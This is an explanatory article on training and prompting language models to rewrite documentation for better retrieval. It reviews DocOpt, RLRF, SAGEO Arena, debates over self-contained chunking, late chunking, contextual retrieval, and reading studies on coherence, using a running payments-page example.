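Uzan and colleagues also tried the simpler reward from the payments example, which measures only similarity to the relevant questions. In a shorter training run on three collections of code, it raised the average nDCG@5 (on a scale of 0 to 100) from 75.6 for the untrained rewriter to 76.1, compared with 76.7 for the ranking reward with irrelevant questions. The choice between these rewards made little difference to retrieval, at least on code.

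### Learning from eight versions at a time

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each version of a document only with the other versions of the same document. Version $j$ gets an advantage

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_j$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the eight versions and $s$ is their standard deviation. Suppose two of the eight versions earn 0.37 and the other six earn nothing. The average is 0.09, so the two have a positive advantage and the six a negative one. Training then makes the word choices in the two good versions slightly more likely and those in the other six slightly less likely.

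If all eight versions leave the ranking unchanged, that document provides no training signal in that round. This problem is common with rewards based on rankings, because many edits change a page's score without changing its rank.

Each run lasted 150 steps, and the program rebuilt the index with fresh rewrites every 50 steps. A penalty kept the model from moving too far from its original behaviour. This indirectly protects the content to some extent, because the untrained model mostly tries to follow its prompt, and the prompt for code forbids changing what the code does.

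Uzan and colleagues trained the rewriter on 20% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Only 21% of the documents in the evaluation were relevant to any training question, so for most documents the rewriter had to use general patterns rather than tailor the text to questions it had seen.

### Large gains on code and almost none on BRIGHT

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a commercial embedding model, had these nDCG@5 scores:

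| Documents | Original text | Best untrained rewriter | DocOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 58.35 | 64.23 | 67.94 |
| StackExchange part of BRIGHT | 16.47 | 15.45 | 16.70 |

On code, the gain put the small model slightly ahead of OpenAI's larger one, which costs 6.5 times as much. About 60% of the gain came from simply having a language model rewrite the code, and training the rewriter added the rest.

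Search rankings are unusually easy to improve for code because the questions are in English and the documents are mostly in a programming language, so even a plain comment gives the retriever something to match. BM25, which depends entirely on shared words, improved most, with its average rising from 15.6 to 46.6. Documentation is already in prose, which leaves less room for improvement.

The BRIGHT result is probably a better guide to documentation. BRIGHT's questions often share few words with the pages that answer them, and connecting the two takes some reasoning. Untrained rewriting lowered the BRIGHT score by about one point, and DocOpt raised it by less than a quarter of a point, so the trained rewriter didn't make the connection between question and page much easier to find.

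Strong retrievers also gained less. Qwen3-Embedding-4B averaged 73.1 on the original code, 71.8 after rewriting by an untrained model and 73.5 after DocOpt. Its score fell from 42.4 to 40.1 with the trained rewriter on FreshStack, one of the four collections, which includes technical documentation as well as code. The smaller Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B also fell there, from 37.4 to 36.7, though Jina-ColBERT-V2 rose from 18.0 to 20.5. A company with a good embedding model and ordinary prose might therefore gain very little from a system like this, or might get worse results than if it left the text alone.

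For page images, the comparison is between ways of turning an image into text. With Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, text from ordinary character recognition averaged about 39.5. Descriptions by Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 37.3, those by GPT-5.4-mini 46.9, and those by a small 2-billion-parameter open model 52.5. Training that small model with DocOpt raised its score to 57.4. A curation agent's general ability is evidently a poor guide to how well a retriever will find what it writes.

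### The text that came out

Uzan and colleagues place no limit on the form of a rewrite, which can compress, restructure or rephrase the original. If a ranking reward always led to fragments, some sign of it should have appeared in the documents' length.

Rewriting made the documents longer. In DS-1000, a collection of data science problems, the original code averaged 183 tokens (words or pieces of words). The average was 382 after untrained rewriting and 346 after rewriting trained with DocOpt, which is still nearly twice the original length. Uzan and colleagues conclude that the trained rewriter refines the text selectively and keeps the useful information. The lengths are consistent with that, but they don't show which information it kept.

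The paper's example is a short function with a loop. The rewriter added comments in English and changed the condition `while b` to `while b != 0`, which is equivalent for whole numbers but easier to read. The function moved from second place to first for its question, raising nDCG@5 from 0.63 to 1. A programmer would probably welcome all of these edits.

Much of the improvement may come from the prompt. Its instructions are to "improve this code snippet", preserve the exact behaviour, add no facts or assumptions that the source doesn't support, and be concise. Its suggestions include a short summary, helpful comments and clearer variable names. The prompt for page images calls for a summary followed by details, including all visible text and numbers, but has no rule against adding facts.

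These results are mildly reassuring about fragmentation, but they provide little evidence about lost reasoning. A function contains instructions and usually few reasons, so the rewriter had little reasoning to delete, and it couldn't have added much either. A model can read a line that sets the maximum number of attempts to three and write a comment explaining that the service makes three attempts, but it can't learn about the bank from that line.

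The retriever's settings can also affect which parts of the text matter. In these experiments, Jina-ColBERT-V2 processed only the first 256 tokens of a document, so with that retriever, later text had no effect on the reward. A rewriter could have put the answer at the top and cut any explanation past that limit without lowering its reward.

### Nobody checked whether the rewrites were true

The reward doesn't account for human readers or factual fidelity, and Uzan and colleagues measured neither. The prompt includes rules, but training doesn't check whether the model obeyed them. If a rewrite with a wrong comment ranked higher than an accurate one, training would make wrong comments of that kind more likely.

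Makroo, Pattisapu and colleagues use a similar objective in *ReSuMe*, where they train a summariser with GRPO and describe the reward as based on "retrieval relevance rather than linguistic quality." Adding a term for fidelity is not especially hard, though. *Rewrite-to-Rank* (2025) describes an advertisement rewriter trained for both similarity to the query and faithfulness to the original. Advertisers have reason to want this, since a false claim about a product can be expensive.

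In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained language models to edit passages of about 150 words in a simulated contest, and measured fidelity but did not reward it. Five models start from the same passage and revise it over 30 rounds, seeing only how the passages rank for a query. The model trains on pairs of passages, one ranked first and one ranked last, and learns to write more like the higher-ranked one. The best trained model won 60% of rounds against untrained rivals built on other language models, compared with 20% expected by chance and 11% for its strongest rival.

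A separate model measured fidelity as the share of sentences in the edited passage that followed from the original. The trained editor scored higher than the untrained one in most rounds, which suggests that a gain in ranking doesn't always reduce accuracy. Mordo and colleagues call fidelity in the first four rounds relatively high because it was above 0.5, but a score only slightly above 0.5 would mean that almost half of the sentences didn't follow from the original.

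This check also detects additions but not deletions. The fragment "Maximum attempts: 3" would get a perfect score because it follows from the full payments page. Detecting lost reasoning would also require checking whether each sentence of the original follows from the rewrite. The sentence about the bank's threshold would fail that check. Mordo and colleagues suggest rewarding fidelity as future work, but a reward that used only their measure would not penalize deletions.

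### When the company changes its retriever

Uzan and colleagues also tested rewriters with retrievers they weren't trained for. For page images, a retriever scored lower with descriptions from a rewriter trained for a retriever from a different family than with descriptions from the untrained rewriter. This comparison doesn't include the original text, so the trained rewriter's descriptions could still have been better than no rewriting.

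Mordo and colleagues found that training carried over better, though unevenly. The editor that won 60% of rounds had trained on the rankings of one version of the retriever E5. It won only 27 to 29% when another version of E5, Contriever or BM25 did the ranking, and its lead over the best untrained rival under Contriever (28% to 25%) was not statistically significant. An editor trained on Contriever's rankings won 44 to 58% of rounds under the other three retrievers. These win rates compare competitors who were all rewriting, so they don't measure whether a passage ranked better than its original would have. They do suggest that training on some retrievers' rankings carries over better than training on others'.

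The difference between the two studies may come from the task. Describing a page image leaves a rewriter many choices about what to mention and in what order, and perhaps more of those choices suit only one retriever. Neither study tested that explanation.

How much poor transfer harms a company depends mostly on where the rewrites are stored. Companies replace their embedding models from time to time, as better or cheaper ones appear. If the rewrites exist only in the search index, the company can replace them with new ones made from the original documents. If the agent has edited the source text, employees are left reading pages tuned to a retriever that nobody uses any more, and the next agent has to start from those pages. Even a large gain in ranking is therefore a weak reason for a permanent edit, unless the edit would also be worth making for human readers.

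A partial safeguard would be to score each rewrite with several retrievers from different families and keep only the edits that raise the score under most of them. Naming the payment service or adding a descriptive title would be more likely to pass than a phrase that happens to suit one model. This safeguard wouldn't protect the bank's rule, because deleting text that few questions mention could raise the score under every retriever.

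### Rewriting the body or the headings

DocOpt learns from the retriever's rankings. Much of the advice about writing for AI search is not based on such feedback and consists of general instructions to sound authoritative, add statistics or use simpler words. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested ten such rewriting strategies in *SAGEO Arena*, using a collection of about 171,000 web pages and 2,700 queries from nine fields.

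For each query, BM25 retrieved 100 passages, a reranker reordered them, and a language model wrote an answer from the top ten, citing its sources. Kim and colleagues picked one of the pages behind those ten passages at random, had GPT-5-mini rewrite it without seeing the query, put it back in the collection and ran the search again. The rewriter worked on the body text, on the structural fields (the title, the short description, the headings and the machine-readable markup), or on both. The averages over the ten strategies were as follows:

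| Part of the page that the model rewrote | Share of target pages in the top 20 results | Share cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Body text | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Structural fields | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.48 |

All ten strategies lowered retrieval when they changed only the body. The strategy that added technical terms lowered the share to 0.50, partly by replacing words people search for, such as "eating," which became "alimentary routines." AutoGEO, a strategy that follows rules learned from what AI search engines tend to cite, did worst at 0.37. It made pages much longer and the query's words a smaller part of the text.

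Simplifying the language also lowered the share, to 0.52, which counts against the view that good writing for people is automatically good for search. Most of that loss probably comes from BM25, which doesn't match a word to its simpler synonym. With a dense retriever, simplifying lowered the share only from 0.68 to 0.65, and the average over all ten strategies was 0.66. Together with the results of untrained rewriting on BRIGHT, this suggests that asking a model to improve prose without feedback from the retriever tends to make it slightly harder to retrieve.

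The gains from structural fields come partly from how Kim and colleagues built the search system. It ranks the title, description, headings, markup and passage separately and weights them equally, so the passage accounts for only a small share of the final ranking. They also tested these fields only with BM25 as the retriever. A system that gives body text more weight would probably show a smaller gain.

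Still, this kind of edit can also help human readers. In one case, the title "Panel Clarifies Advice" became "IOM Panel Clarifies Vitamin D Guidance," which makes the page's subject clearer. A similar edit to the payments page could add a heading such as "Why we limit payment attempts to three." This would add words that people search for and show a hurried reader that the limit has a reason, without changing the explanation.

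The experiment also shows that a retrieval score can favor the wrong rewriter. Kim and colleagues had three language models rewrite the same pages and counted how often each model's version ranked highest. Llama-3.3-70B's rewrites averaged 296 words and were dense with keywords, while GPT-5-mini's averaged 782 words. Llama's version won 42.2% of the time at first-stage retrieval and GPT-5-mini's won 38.0%, so a company that judged its agent by that stage would have picked Llama. But GPT-5-mini's version won far more often after reranking (63.1% to 13.0%) and in citations in the answer (73.2% to 7.0%). For a query about useful shortcuts in the text editor Vim, GPT-5-mini's page listed the shortcuts, while Llama's opened with an unrelated introduction.

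Losses at the reranking stage are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues chose every target page from the top ten before the rewrite, so the share of pages in the top ten started at 1.00 and could not rise. Even random changes would have pushed some pages out.

No people read the rewritten pages or the answers. GPT-5.4 judged that 88.9% of answers met the need behind the query before the rewrites and 87.3% did after. Kim and colleagues had expected little change, since each answer draws on several documents and only one of them had been rewritten. If a curation agent rewrote the whole store, no unchanged documents would remain to limit the effect on answers.

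## The dispute over writing in self-contained chunks

An obvious source of instructions for a curation agent is the advice that software companies now publish for documentation writers. Much of that advice comes down to writing every section so that it still makes sense when a retriever returns it without the rest of the page.

### What the guides recommend

Kapa gives the example of a section headed "Configure timeouts" that never names the product, CloudSync. A retriever may miss the section when someone asks how to configure CloudSync timeouts, so Kapa would put the name in both the heading and the text. It also advises writers to list prerequisites, quote error messages exactly and watch for phrases like "as mentioned above".

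Amplitude's *Structuring Documentation for AI Readers* requires that every section be able to answer a question without earlier context. DigitalOcean's *LLM-Friendly Content*, from March 2026, asks for headings that make sense by themselves and a first paragraph that assumes no other reading. If a feature works only in some regions, every page about it has to say so, not just link to another page. Splunk's *Optimizing documentation for AI* adds that sentences should be short, with one idea each, and that every "this" or "it" should have a clear referent.

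Like Kapa, Amplitude sells a related product, and its guide ends with a pitch for its help-centre software. The DigitalOcean and Splunk guides are house style guides and don't promote a product.

Guides disagree about how self-contained each chunk should be. *On Writing for AI* (Gava, Pahl and Collins, 2025), a guide from the cable industry's research lab CableLabs and an outside consultant, warns that restating and paraphrasing often make RAG systems less accurate, and recommends that each section build on the one before. Splunk also tells writers not to duplicate effort across pages. Even Kapa sees no need to repeat the product's name in every sentence, because its software also uses web addresses and parent headings to identify a chunk's topic.

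### What the advice does to a page people read

Most of these recommendations would plausibly help people too. Employees who search a manual often land in the middle of it, as a retriever does. One of Kapa's "before" examples reads, in full, "Now change the endpoint to your new URL and save the configuration." The rewritten version names the product and the menu and lists the steps, which helps anyone who hasn't just read the previous section.

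Repeating context makes documentation longer and harder to maintain, though. Under DigitalOcean's rule, the bank's lock after five failed attempts would belong on the payments page, on the page about the client library and on any page about failed renewals. Someone who opens only one of them would see the warning, but someone who reads all three would see it three times. If the bank moved its threshold to eight, someone would have to correct every copy. Splunk's suggestion of reusable components would make the corrections easier but would not shorten the pages.

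The advice about splitting is riskier. Amplitude tells writers to break up any document that mixes reference material with explanation, and to link the parts. The payments page mixes the two, so splitting it would produce a reference page with "Maximum attempts: 3" and a separate article explaining why, which a hurried engineer might never open. Kapa instead recommends keeping a fact and its constraints in the same paragraph or in adjacent ones, because nobody can predict exactly where the software will cut a page. A curation agent could therefore split the page or keep it whole and be following published guidance either way.

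An argument can also disappear when every fact in it survives. Suppose an agent rewrote the payments page as three independent sections:

- The payment service makes at most three attempts to charge a card.
- The bank locks an account after five failed attempts to charge a card.
- The client library adds one attempt to the limit set in the payment service.

Each section is true and makes sense alone. But a cap of four is unsafe only because four plus one is five, and no section includes that step. An engineer would have to find the last two sections and think to add the numbers. Measuring how much this harms understanding would require reading experiments.

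Gava and colleagues are unusually open about the conflict between what people need and what RAG systems need. Accessibility guidelines recommend at most 125 characters for alternative text, the image description that screen readers read aloud. When Gava and colleagues applied that limit in their experiments, language models were much worse at answering questions about images. They recommend short descriptions in documents for people and long ones in documents for RAG. If keeping two copies is impractical, they recommend explaining the image in the surrounding text. They also advise cutting long asides and jokes if this doesn't interfere with how people use the document.

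### Google's objection

In an episode of Google's podcast Search Off the Record published on January 8, 2026, Danny Sullivan, formerly the company's public liaison for search, asked publishers not to break their content into "bite-sized chunks" for language models. He also asked them not to produce separate versions for language models and the web, as quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google doesn’t want you to create bite-sized chunks of your content*. He said he had checked with Google engineers, who agreed.

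Sullivan conceded that chunking might give some publishers an advantage, perhaps in more than a few edge cases. He expected any advantage to fade as ranking systems got better at rewarding text written for people. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) interpreted his remarks as implying that chunking doesn't work in Google Search even now. Search Engine Land, owned by the marketing-software company Semrush, acknowledged that it had published many columns in favour of chunking.

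In written guidance announced in May, Google (2026) says publishers don't need to split pages into small pieces, because its systems can find the relevant part of a page that covers several topics. They don't need to write in a special way either, since the systems understand synonyms. Making a separate page for every way of phrasing a search, mainly to manipulate rankings, violates Google's spam policy.

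Google objects to splitting text and rewriting it for machines, but the same guidance recommends clear headings and sections, so Google and the documentation guides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Google offers no data for its position, which also serves its own interests because pages written to influence its rankings make ranking harder.

### Why a company's store is different

A columnist at Search Engine Journal argued that a tactic can be wrong for Google Search without being wrong for AI agents. The same caution applies to a company's own documentation. Google's AI features run several related searches for one question, using its main ranking systems to find whole web pages, and then pick out the relevant information. A company may have only an off-the-shelf embedding model and a program that cuts the text every few hundred characters. Google might well find the section on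 CloudSync timeouts that such a system would miss. A company may also have only one page that answers a given question, while the web usually has many.

Sullivan's forecast depends on Google continuing to improve its ranking. A company's retriever improves only when someone replaces it, but pages split into chunks to suit the old retriever may then lose their advantage too, so part of his warning still applies.

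Whether to write in self-contained chunks probably depends most on who controls the index. Publishers can't change how Google indexes their pages, so they can only change the text. A company that indexes its own documentation can change both, so before it has writers or agents repeat the product's name in every section, it can check whether the indexing software could add the name instead.

### Letting the index supply the context

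The guides are right that chunks are hard to find when they depend on the rest of the document. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) shows this using documents about football whose paragraphs were mostly self-contained. A language model removed more and more of the information given elsewhere in the document, such as the subject's name, while the questions still used that name. The scores of standard retrievers dropped sharply, but those of retrievers that took the rest of the document into account did not. Most retrieval benchmarks don't show this difference because their chunks are already self-contained.

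One way to use the rest of the document is late chunking, which Günther, Mohr and colleagues (2024), in *Late Chunking*, introduced. Instead of splitting the document first, the system runs the embedding model over the whole text, or about ten pages of it at a time. The model produces a list of numbers for every token, and each list reflects the surrounding text as well as the token itself. Only then does the system divide the tokens into chunks and average the lists within each chunk:

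$$e_i = \frac{1}{|c_i|}\sum_{t \in c_i} h_t$$

where $c_i$ is the set of tokens in chunk $i$, $h_t$ is the list for token $t$ and $e_i$ is the chunk's embedding.

In a Wikipedia article on Berlin, one sentence begins "The city is also one of the states of Germany" and doesn't name Berlin. When the model embedded that sentence alone, its similarity to the word "Berlin" was 0.75. Without any change to the wording, late chunking raised the similarity to 0.85, about the same as for the sentence that does name the city.

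The average gains were modest. Across three embedding models and four datasets, late chunking raised nDCG@10 by 1.5 to 1.9 points, from about 52. It was not useful when the researchers hid a short fact in a long document about something else, since the surrounding text was then irrelevant. (Günther and colleagues work for Jina AI, which sells embedding models, and the database company Weaviate.)

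Late chunking also makes the chunks of a document more alike. Günther and colleagues compared five sentences from an invented financial report with a question about revenue growth. With ordinary chunking, the similarities ranged from 0.52 to 0.85, and a sentence without the answer ranked first. With late chunking, they ranged from 0.80 to 0.85, and the sentence with the answer ranked first by only 0.009. The training method in *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* addresses this by penalising a model when it confuses a chunk with its neighbours from the same document.

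A second method, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, adds words to the chunk. A language model receives a whole document and one of its chunks, and writes 50 to 100 tokens that place the chunk in the document. The system puts this text in front of the chunk before indexing it. If a chunk gives the company's revenue growth as 3% without naming the company or the quarter, the added text supplies both. On the payments page, the sentence about the bank might get a prefix that employees reading the page would never see: "From the page on payment attempts; explains why the limit is three."

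In Anthropic's tests on code, fiction and scientific papers, adding context to each chunk reduced the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20 results from 5.7% to 3.7%. Adding BM25 search over the same expanded chunks reduced it to 2.9%, and adding a reranker as well reduced it to 1.9%. Only the first drop isolates the effect of the added context, because the later ones also come from extra search methods.

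Anthropic, which sells the language model, put the cost at $1.02 per million tokens of documents. At that price, processing 10,000 documents of 8,000 tokens each would cost about $82. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* calls such methods prohibitively expensive for thousands of documents, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. Anthropic also says that annotating chunks by hand would be far too much work, although writers who follow the guides do something similar. For a store of less than 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages, the company suggests skipping retrieval and giving the model everything.

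The most extreme splitting also happens inside the index. *Dense X Retrieval* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divided English Wikipedia into propositions that each state one fact and can't be split further. A proposition must also be self-contained, so "the tower" becomes "the Leaning Tower of Pisa". A language model produced 257 million propositions, averaging 11 words each. In a sample of 445, 1.3% were not fully supported by the source passage and 3.1% were not self-contained.

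The system searches the propositions but returns the original passages, as in parent-child chunking. Each passage gets the score of its best-matching proposition. With the retriever Contriever, the share of questions with an answer in the top five passages rose from 43.0% to 52.7%. Two retrievers trained on labelled search data gained less than three percentage points. All three retrievers are old, and the gain with a current one could be even smaller.

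For a curation agent, the scoring rule may matter more than the gain. Only the best match counts, so deleting the bank's rule from the payments page could not raise the page's score. This kind of index therefore removes the incentive to delete text, but the agent could still raise the score by packing the question's words into one sentence. The benefit also depends on returning the whole passage. Chen and colleagues also tested giving the language model the propositions instead to save space, in which case the model might receive only the fragment.

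### How much the splitting matters

Merola and Singh (2025) found less encouraging results in *Reconstructing Context*, an outside comparison of contextual retrieval and late chunking on 50 medical queries and about 300 documents. Ordinary chunks had an nDCG@5 of 0.303, late chunking 0.309, and contextual retrieval with BM25 and a reranker 0.317. These differences are tiny for 50 queries. However, a small language model wrote the context, and a better one might have raised the contextual retrieval score further.

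On the larger collection, late chunking raised the score of one of Jina's models from 0.374 to 0.380 but lowered BGE-M3's from 0.246 to 0.070. The drop is probably because BGE-M3 normally takes its embedding from a single marker at the start of the text instead of averaging over all tokens. Merola and Singh conclude that neither technique is a definitive solution.

Some evidence suggests that better splitting matters a lot. *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026) cites a clinical test by Gomez-Cabello and colleagues in which results were rated at least somewhat accurate in 87% of cases with adaptive chunks, compared with 50% with fixed-length chunks.

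Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, studied a harder document, a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat that consists mostly of tables. Its figures are in either lakh (100,000) or crore (10 million), and the header that states the unit is typically 13 lines above the figure. When they cut the report every 2,000 characters, 18.0% of the chunks with figures had no unit. They then wrote a program that searched backwards for the nearest header and copied it into the chunk, which reduced the share to 0.3%. The program automatically adds the repetition that the guides ask of writers, without changing the report. It was less successful with dates, leaving 28.9% of those chunks without a fiscal year.

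With this program in place, Tamang and colleagues asked 51 questions and varied both the length of the chunks and the number that the language model received. The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

| Chunk length | 4 chunks | 8 chunks | 16 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 characters | 17.6 | 17.6 | 35.3 |
| 4,000 characters | 19.6 | 21.6 | 29.4 |

Doubling the number of short chunks from 8 to 16 doubled accuracy. Tamang and colleagues write that chunk length changed accuracy by less than four points, but the difference in their results with 16 chunks is 5.9 points, or three questions.

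Their explanation is that retrieving more chunks makes one of them more likely to include the missing header. Sixteen short chunks contain about as much text as eight long ones but led to 35.3% correct answers instead of 21.6%, so the amount of text alone can't be the reason. Drawing on more places in the report may help. The test had only fifty-one questions about one set of tables, which is too few to confirm that and weak evidence about documentation in prose.

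The choice of search method made a larger difference. BM25 reached 51.0% with eight chunks. An agent that searched the unchunked report and chose which lines to read reached 58.8%, which was not significantly better than BM25. Such an agent can scroll up from a figure to its header, so writers don't have to repeat the header. Tamang and colleagues built both the agent and the test, and they added questions in areas where they knew chunk retrieval was weak, so the agent's lead over the dense retriever may be inflated. Still, a company with poor search results should probably try another retriever before it rewrites its documents.

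### What software can't add

Indexing software can repeat a product name, heading or unit that already appears in the document, but it can't reliably supply information that nobody wrote down. In another of Kapa's examples, setting up webhooks requires a public HTTPS address, a valid certificate and a set of credentials. If no page lists these requirements, a writer has to add them, and people following the instructions will need them as much as the language model does.

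This suggests a way to decide which edits belong in the source text. A company could score an agent's edit with both its ordinary index and one that adds context to each chunk. If the edit raises the score only in the ordinary index, it probably adds only what software could have supplied, and the company can leave the page unchanged. If it raises both scores, the edit may have added missing information or may just match the wording of the test questions more closely, and someone would have to read the page to find out which.

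## Reading experiments on connected and broken-up explanations

When a curation agent splits the payments page into three self-contained sections, it keeps every fact, but readers have to connect the facts themselves. Psychologists have tested what happens when readers have to do this, mostly with school texts. None of the experiments below involved a retriever or a document that an AI had restructured.

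### Remembering a text and understanding the situation

The psychologist Walter Kintsch distinguished between the textbase and the situation model that readers build from a text. *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition* (Long, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) describes the textbase as a network of the ideas the text states and the relations among them. The situation model combines those ideas with what the reader already knows. Someone with a good textbase of the payments page can repeat that the bank locks an account after five failures. With a good situation model, a reader can follow an attempt from the payment service through the client library to the bank, and work out what happens if one of the numbers changes.

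Building either one means connecting sentences. The simplest connection Kintsch and Rawson describe is argument overlap, in which two statements refer to the same concept. When a text doesn't make a connection explicit, readers often have to make a small "bridging" inference. A reader of "The limit is three attempts. The library adds one" has to infer that the library adds one attempt to the three.

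Researchers test the two levels with different kinds of questions. The table gives invented examples for the payments page:

| Kind of question | What the reader needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text-based | One sentence of the text | After how many failed attempts does the bank lock an account? (Five) |
| Bridging inference | Two or more sentences | With a limit of three, how many times might we try a failing card? (Four) |
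| Elaborative inference | The text and outside knowledge | Why would a bank lock an account after repeated failures? (Probably to stop fraud) |
| Problem-solving | The text, applied to a new case | The bank lowers its threshold to four. What is the highest safe limit? (Two) |

Most questions in a search log probably belong in the first row, but the question from the engineer who wants to raise the cap belongs in the last.

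### The 1996 experiments

McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996), in *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, used questions of all four kinds to study coherence. A text is locally coherent if readers can easily connect neighbouring sentences, and globally coherent if they can easily relate its ideas to an overall theme. Felicelli's (2011) summary of the paper describes two experiments with students between sixth and tenth grade.

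In the first experiment, 36 students read one of three versions of an excerpt from a biology textbook. The original had 590 words. A revised version of 821 words clarified the subtopics, and an expanded version of 1,167 words explained how the concepts were connected. The students answered questions before and after reading, and sorted cards labeled with terms into three categories.

Students who read the revised version did better on the questions than those who read the original. The expanded version, almost twice as long as the original, sometimes led to worse comprehension than the revised one. McNamara and colleagues suggested that the extra length made it harder for weaker readers. With only about 12 students per version, this is weak evidence for an ideal length, but it counts against assuming that more explanation always helps.

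In the second experiment, 56 students each read one of four versions of a text on heart disease that differed in local and global coherence. To make the text more coherent, the researchers replaced pronouns with nouns, tied unfamiliar concepts to familiar ones and added connecting words. They also used the same word for the same thing, so that "person" and "cases" became "baby" or "babies".

The coherent text improved recall for all students, according to an article on Brigham Young University's Editing Research site. On the deeper measures (bridging questions, problem-solving questions and the sorting task), students with little background knowledge needed the coherent text to do well, while those with more knowledge did better with the less coherent one.

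McNamara and colleagues' explanation was that knowledgeable readers fill gaps in a text from memory, which connects the text to what they already know. Readers without that knowledge can't fill the gaps. The researchers concluded that spelling everything out irritates readers and keeps them from thinking actively about the content. For this reason, the BYU article suggests that educational texts might use fewer words like "therefore".

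That suggestion would suit company documentation poorly, even if the finding is solid. A teacher may accept a harder text because students learn more from it, but an engineer about to change a payment setting needs the right answer. The company gains little if the engineer remembers the page better but gets the amount wrong.

### Do gaps really help knowledgeable readers?

The finding about knowledgeable readers is much less secure than the finding about beginners. If the students in the second experiment were spread evenly, each version had 14 readers, perhaps seven with high knowledge. Long and colleagues reviewed this work by McNamara and her collaborators and found three patterns on measures of the situation model. Sometimes coherence made no difference, sometimes only knowledgeable readers were affected and did better with the less coherent text, and sometimes coherence had opposite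 effects on the two groups. The 1996 paper contains both the first and third patterns.

Long and colleagues then ran their own experiments with summaries of *Star Trek* episodes. In the first, 108 undergraduates read either a version that explained who everyone was or one that called the same character "Geordi", "LaForge" and "the chief engineer" without saying that these were one person. Afterwards, they judged whether they vividly remembered reading sentences or merely knew that they had seen them. The effect of coherence on vivid memories depended on how much the students knew about *Star Trek*. In a second experiment, the effect of coherence on recollection also depended on knowledge, but its effect on familiarity did not. These results support the idea that background knowledge changes how coherence affects readers, though the experiments tested whether people recognised sentences, not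 whether they could use them to solve problems.

The effect also depends on reading skill. In a later experiment with 143 college students, a text with fewer explicit connections helped only less skilled readers with high knowledge of the subject. Skilled readers with high knowledge did better with the more connected text. A plausible explanation is that skilled readers think actively about any text, while less skilled readers who know the subject skim a connected text and slow down for one with gaps. If so, the gaps helped by changing how people read, and there may be better ways to do that than making the text worse.

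*Contributions of Self-Explanation to Comprehension of High- and Low-Cohesion Texts* (Ozuru, Briner and colleagues, 2010) provides some support for this. Participants explained a text to themselves as they read. When the text had fewer connections between neighbouring sentences, they did better on text-based questions, and the quality of their explanations was more closely related to their comprehension. But the 1996 advantage was on deeper measures, so the two results don't fully match. People looking something up at work also rarely stop to explain each sentence to themselves.

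The preliminary analyses in *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect* found strong effects of prior knowledge and no overall effect of cohesion. That result doesn't rule out the 1996 pattern, because a benefit for some readers and a loss for others could cancel out. It does suggest that in a test of a company's documentation, what readers already know is likely to matter more than how well the sentences connect.

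In *Some good texts are always better*, Gilabert, Martínez and Vidal-Abarca (2005) argue that writers don't have to choose between a text for beginners and a text for experts, because some revisions help both. They compared a history text with two revisions, one that encouraged readers to make inferences and one that reduced the need for them. In an earlier experiment, *Two Procedures To Improve Instructional Text*, the same researchers (Vidal-Abarca, Martinez and Gilabert, 2000) compared two ways of revising a text with 64 eighth graders. Only the revision that prompted readers to infer causes improved inferential learning, and neither improved recall much.

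This might be the most useful idea in the dispute for documentation. The payments page could end with "Before you change the limit, add one and check that the total is below the bank's threshold." That line is shorter than a full explanation, gets a newcomer to do the right sum, and stays correct if the bank changes its threshold. It would probably improve scores on a recall test only a little, and it might not improve a retrieval score at all.

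### Repeated nouns and the word "because"

Some edits that make a text more coherent for people, such as replacing pronouns with nouns and using one term throughout, also improve retrieval.

Hall, Maltby and colleagues (2016) tested this kind of repetition with 60 students who read science texts. The students answered comprehension questions faster and more accurately when the text repeated a noun than when it switched to synonyms. So an agent that used "payment attempts" everywhere, instead of alternating with "tries" and "charges", might well improve the page for both audiences. This supports the view that what is good writing for people is mostly good writing for retrievers too. It doesn't support keyword stuffing, because the researchers compared repeating a noun with using a synonym and didn't test whether mentioning a term ten times works better than mentioning it three times.

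In a second experiment, 52 students read texts that joined statements with "because", with "and", or with no connective. They read the "because" version fastest. A similarity score gives an agent little reason to choose "because" over "and". "We allow three attempts because the bank locks accounts after five" covers the same topics as a version with "and" and shares almost all its words, so their embeddings are probably very close. If the agent splits the sentence into two chunks, it has to drop the "because".

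### What developers say about scattered documentation

Most evidence about working documentation comes from asking people who use it. For *A field study of API learning obstacles*, Robillard and DeLine (2010) collected the experiences of more than 440 Microsoft developers who were learning APIs, the sets of functions through which one piece of software uses another. In a first survey, 50 of 80 respondents named learning resources, such as documentation and examples, as an obstacle. In a later survey of 334 developers, documentation problems were the most severe kind of obstacle.

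Interview participants repeatedly mentioned missing reasons. At least eight described benefits of knowing what an API's designers had intended, including avoiding misuse, choosing between apparent solutions and understanding poor performance. One architect complained that the documentation for a graphics feature didn't mention that its designers meant it for a few small images because of the memory it used. This is very close to the example of the payments page without the bank's rule, where a limit also exists for a good reason and people learn the reason when something goes wrong.

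Not everyone wanted more explanation. One survey respondent warned that documenting intent too fully turns every mismatch between intent and behaviour into a bug that the team must fix. Robillard and DeLine cite earlier interviews by Nykaza and colleagues in which developers wanted learning material to focus on how to do things, not necessarily on why. Robillard and DeLine recommend documenting intent only where it is needed, for example where the correct use isn't self-evident. The limit of three attempts would qualify, since the number looks arbitrary and changing it in an obvious way does damage.

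The developers agreed much more about fragmentation. They strongly preferred fairly continuous documentation to a web of small articles. Some didn't know where to start, and others wasted time because they never found information that existed. One architect described finding an explanation in the documentation only after a failure, when it was clear what to look for. Another developer pointed out that scrolling through one long page and using the browser's search is faster than moving among a dozen short ones.

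Books were especially popular with older and more experienced developers. This doesn't directly contradict the finding that knowledgeable readers can benefit from gaps, since experienced developers may still be beginners with a particular API. Seniority is a poor measure of the background knowledge that matters for a given page.

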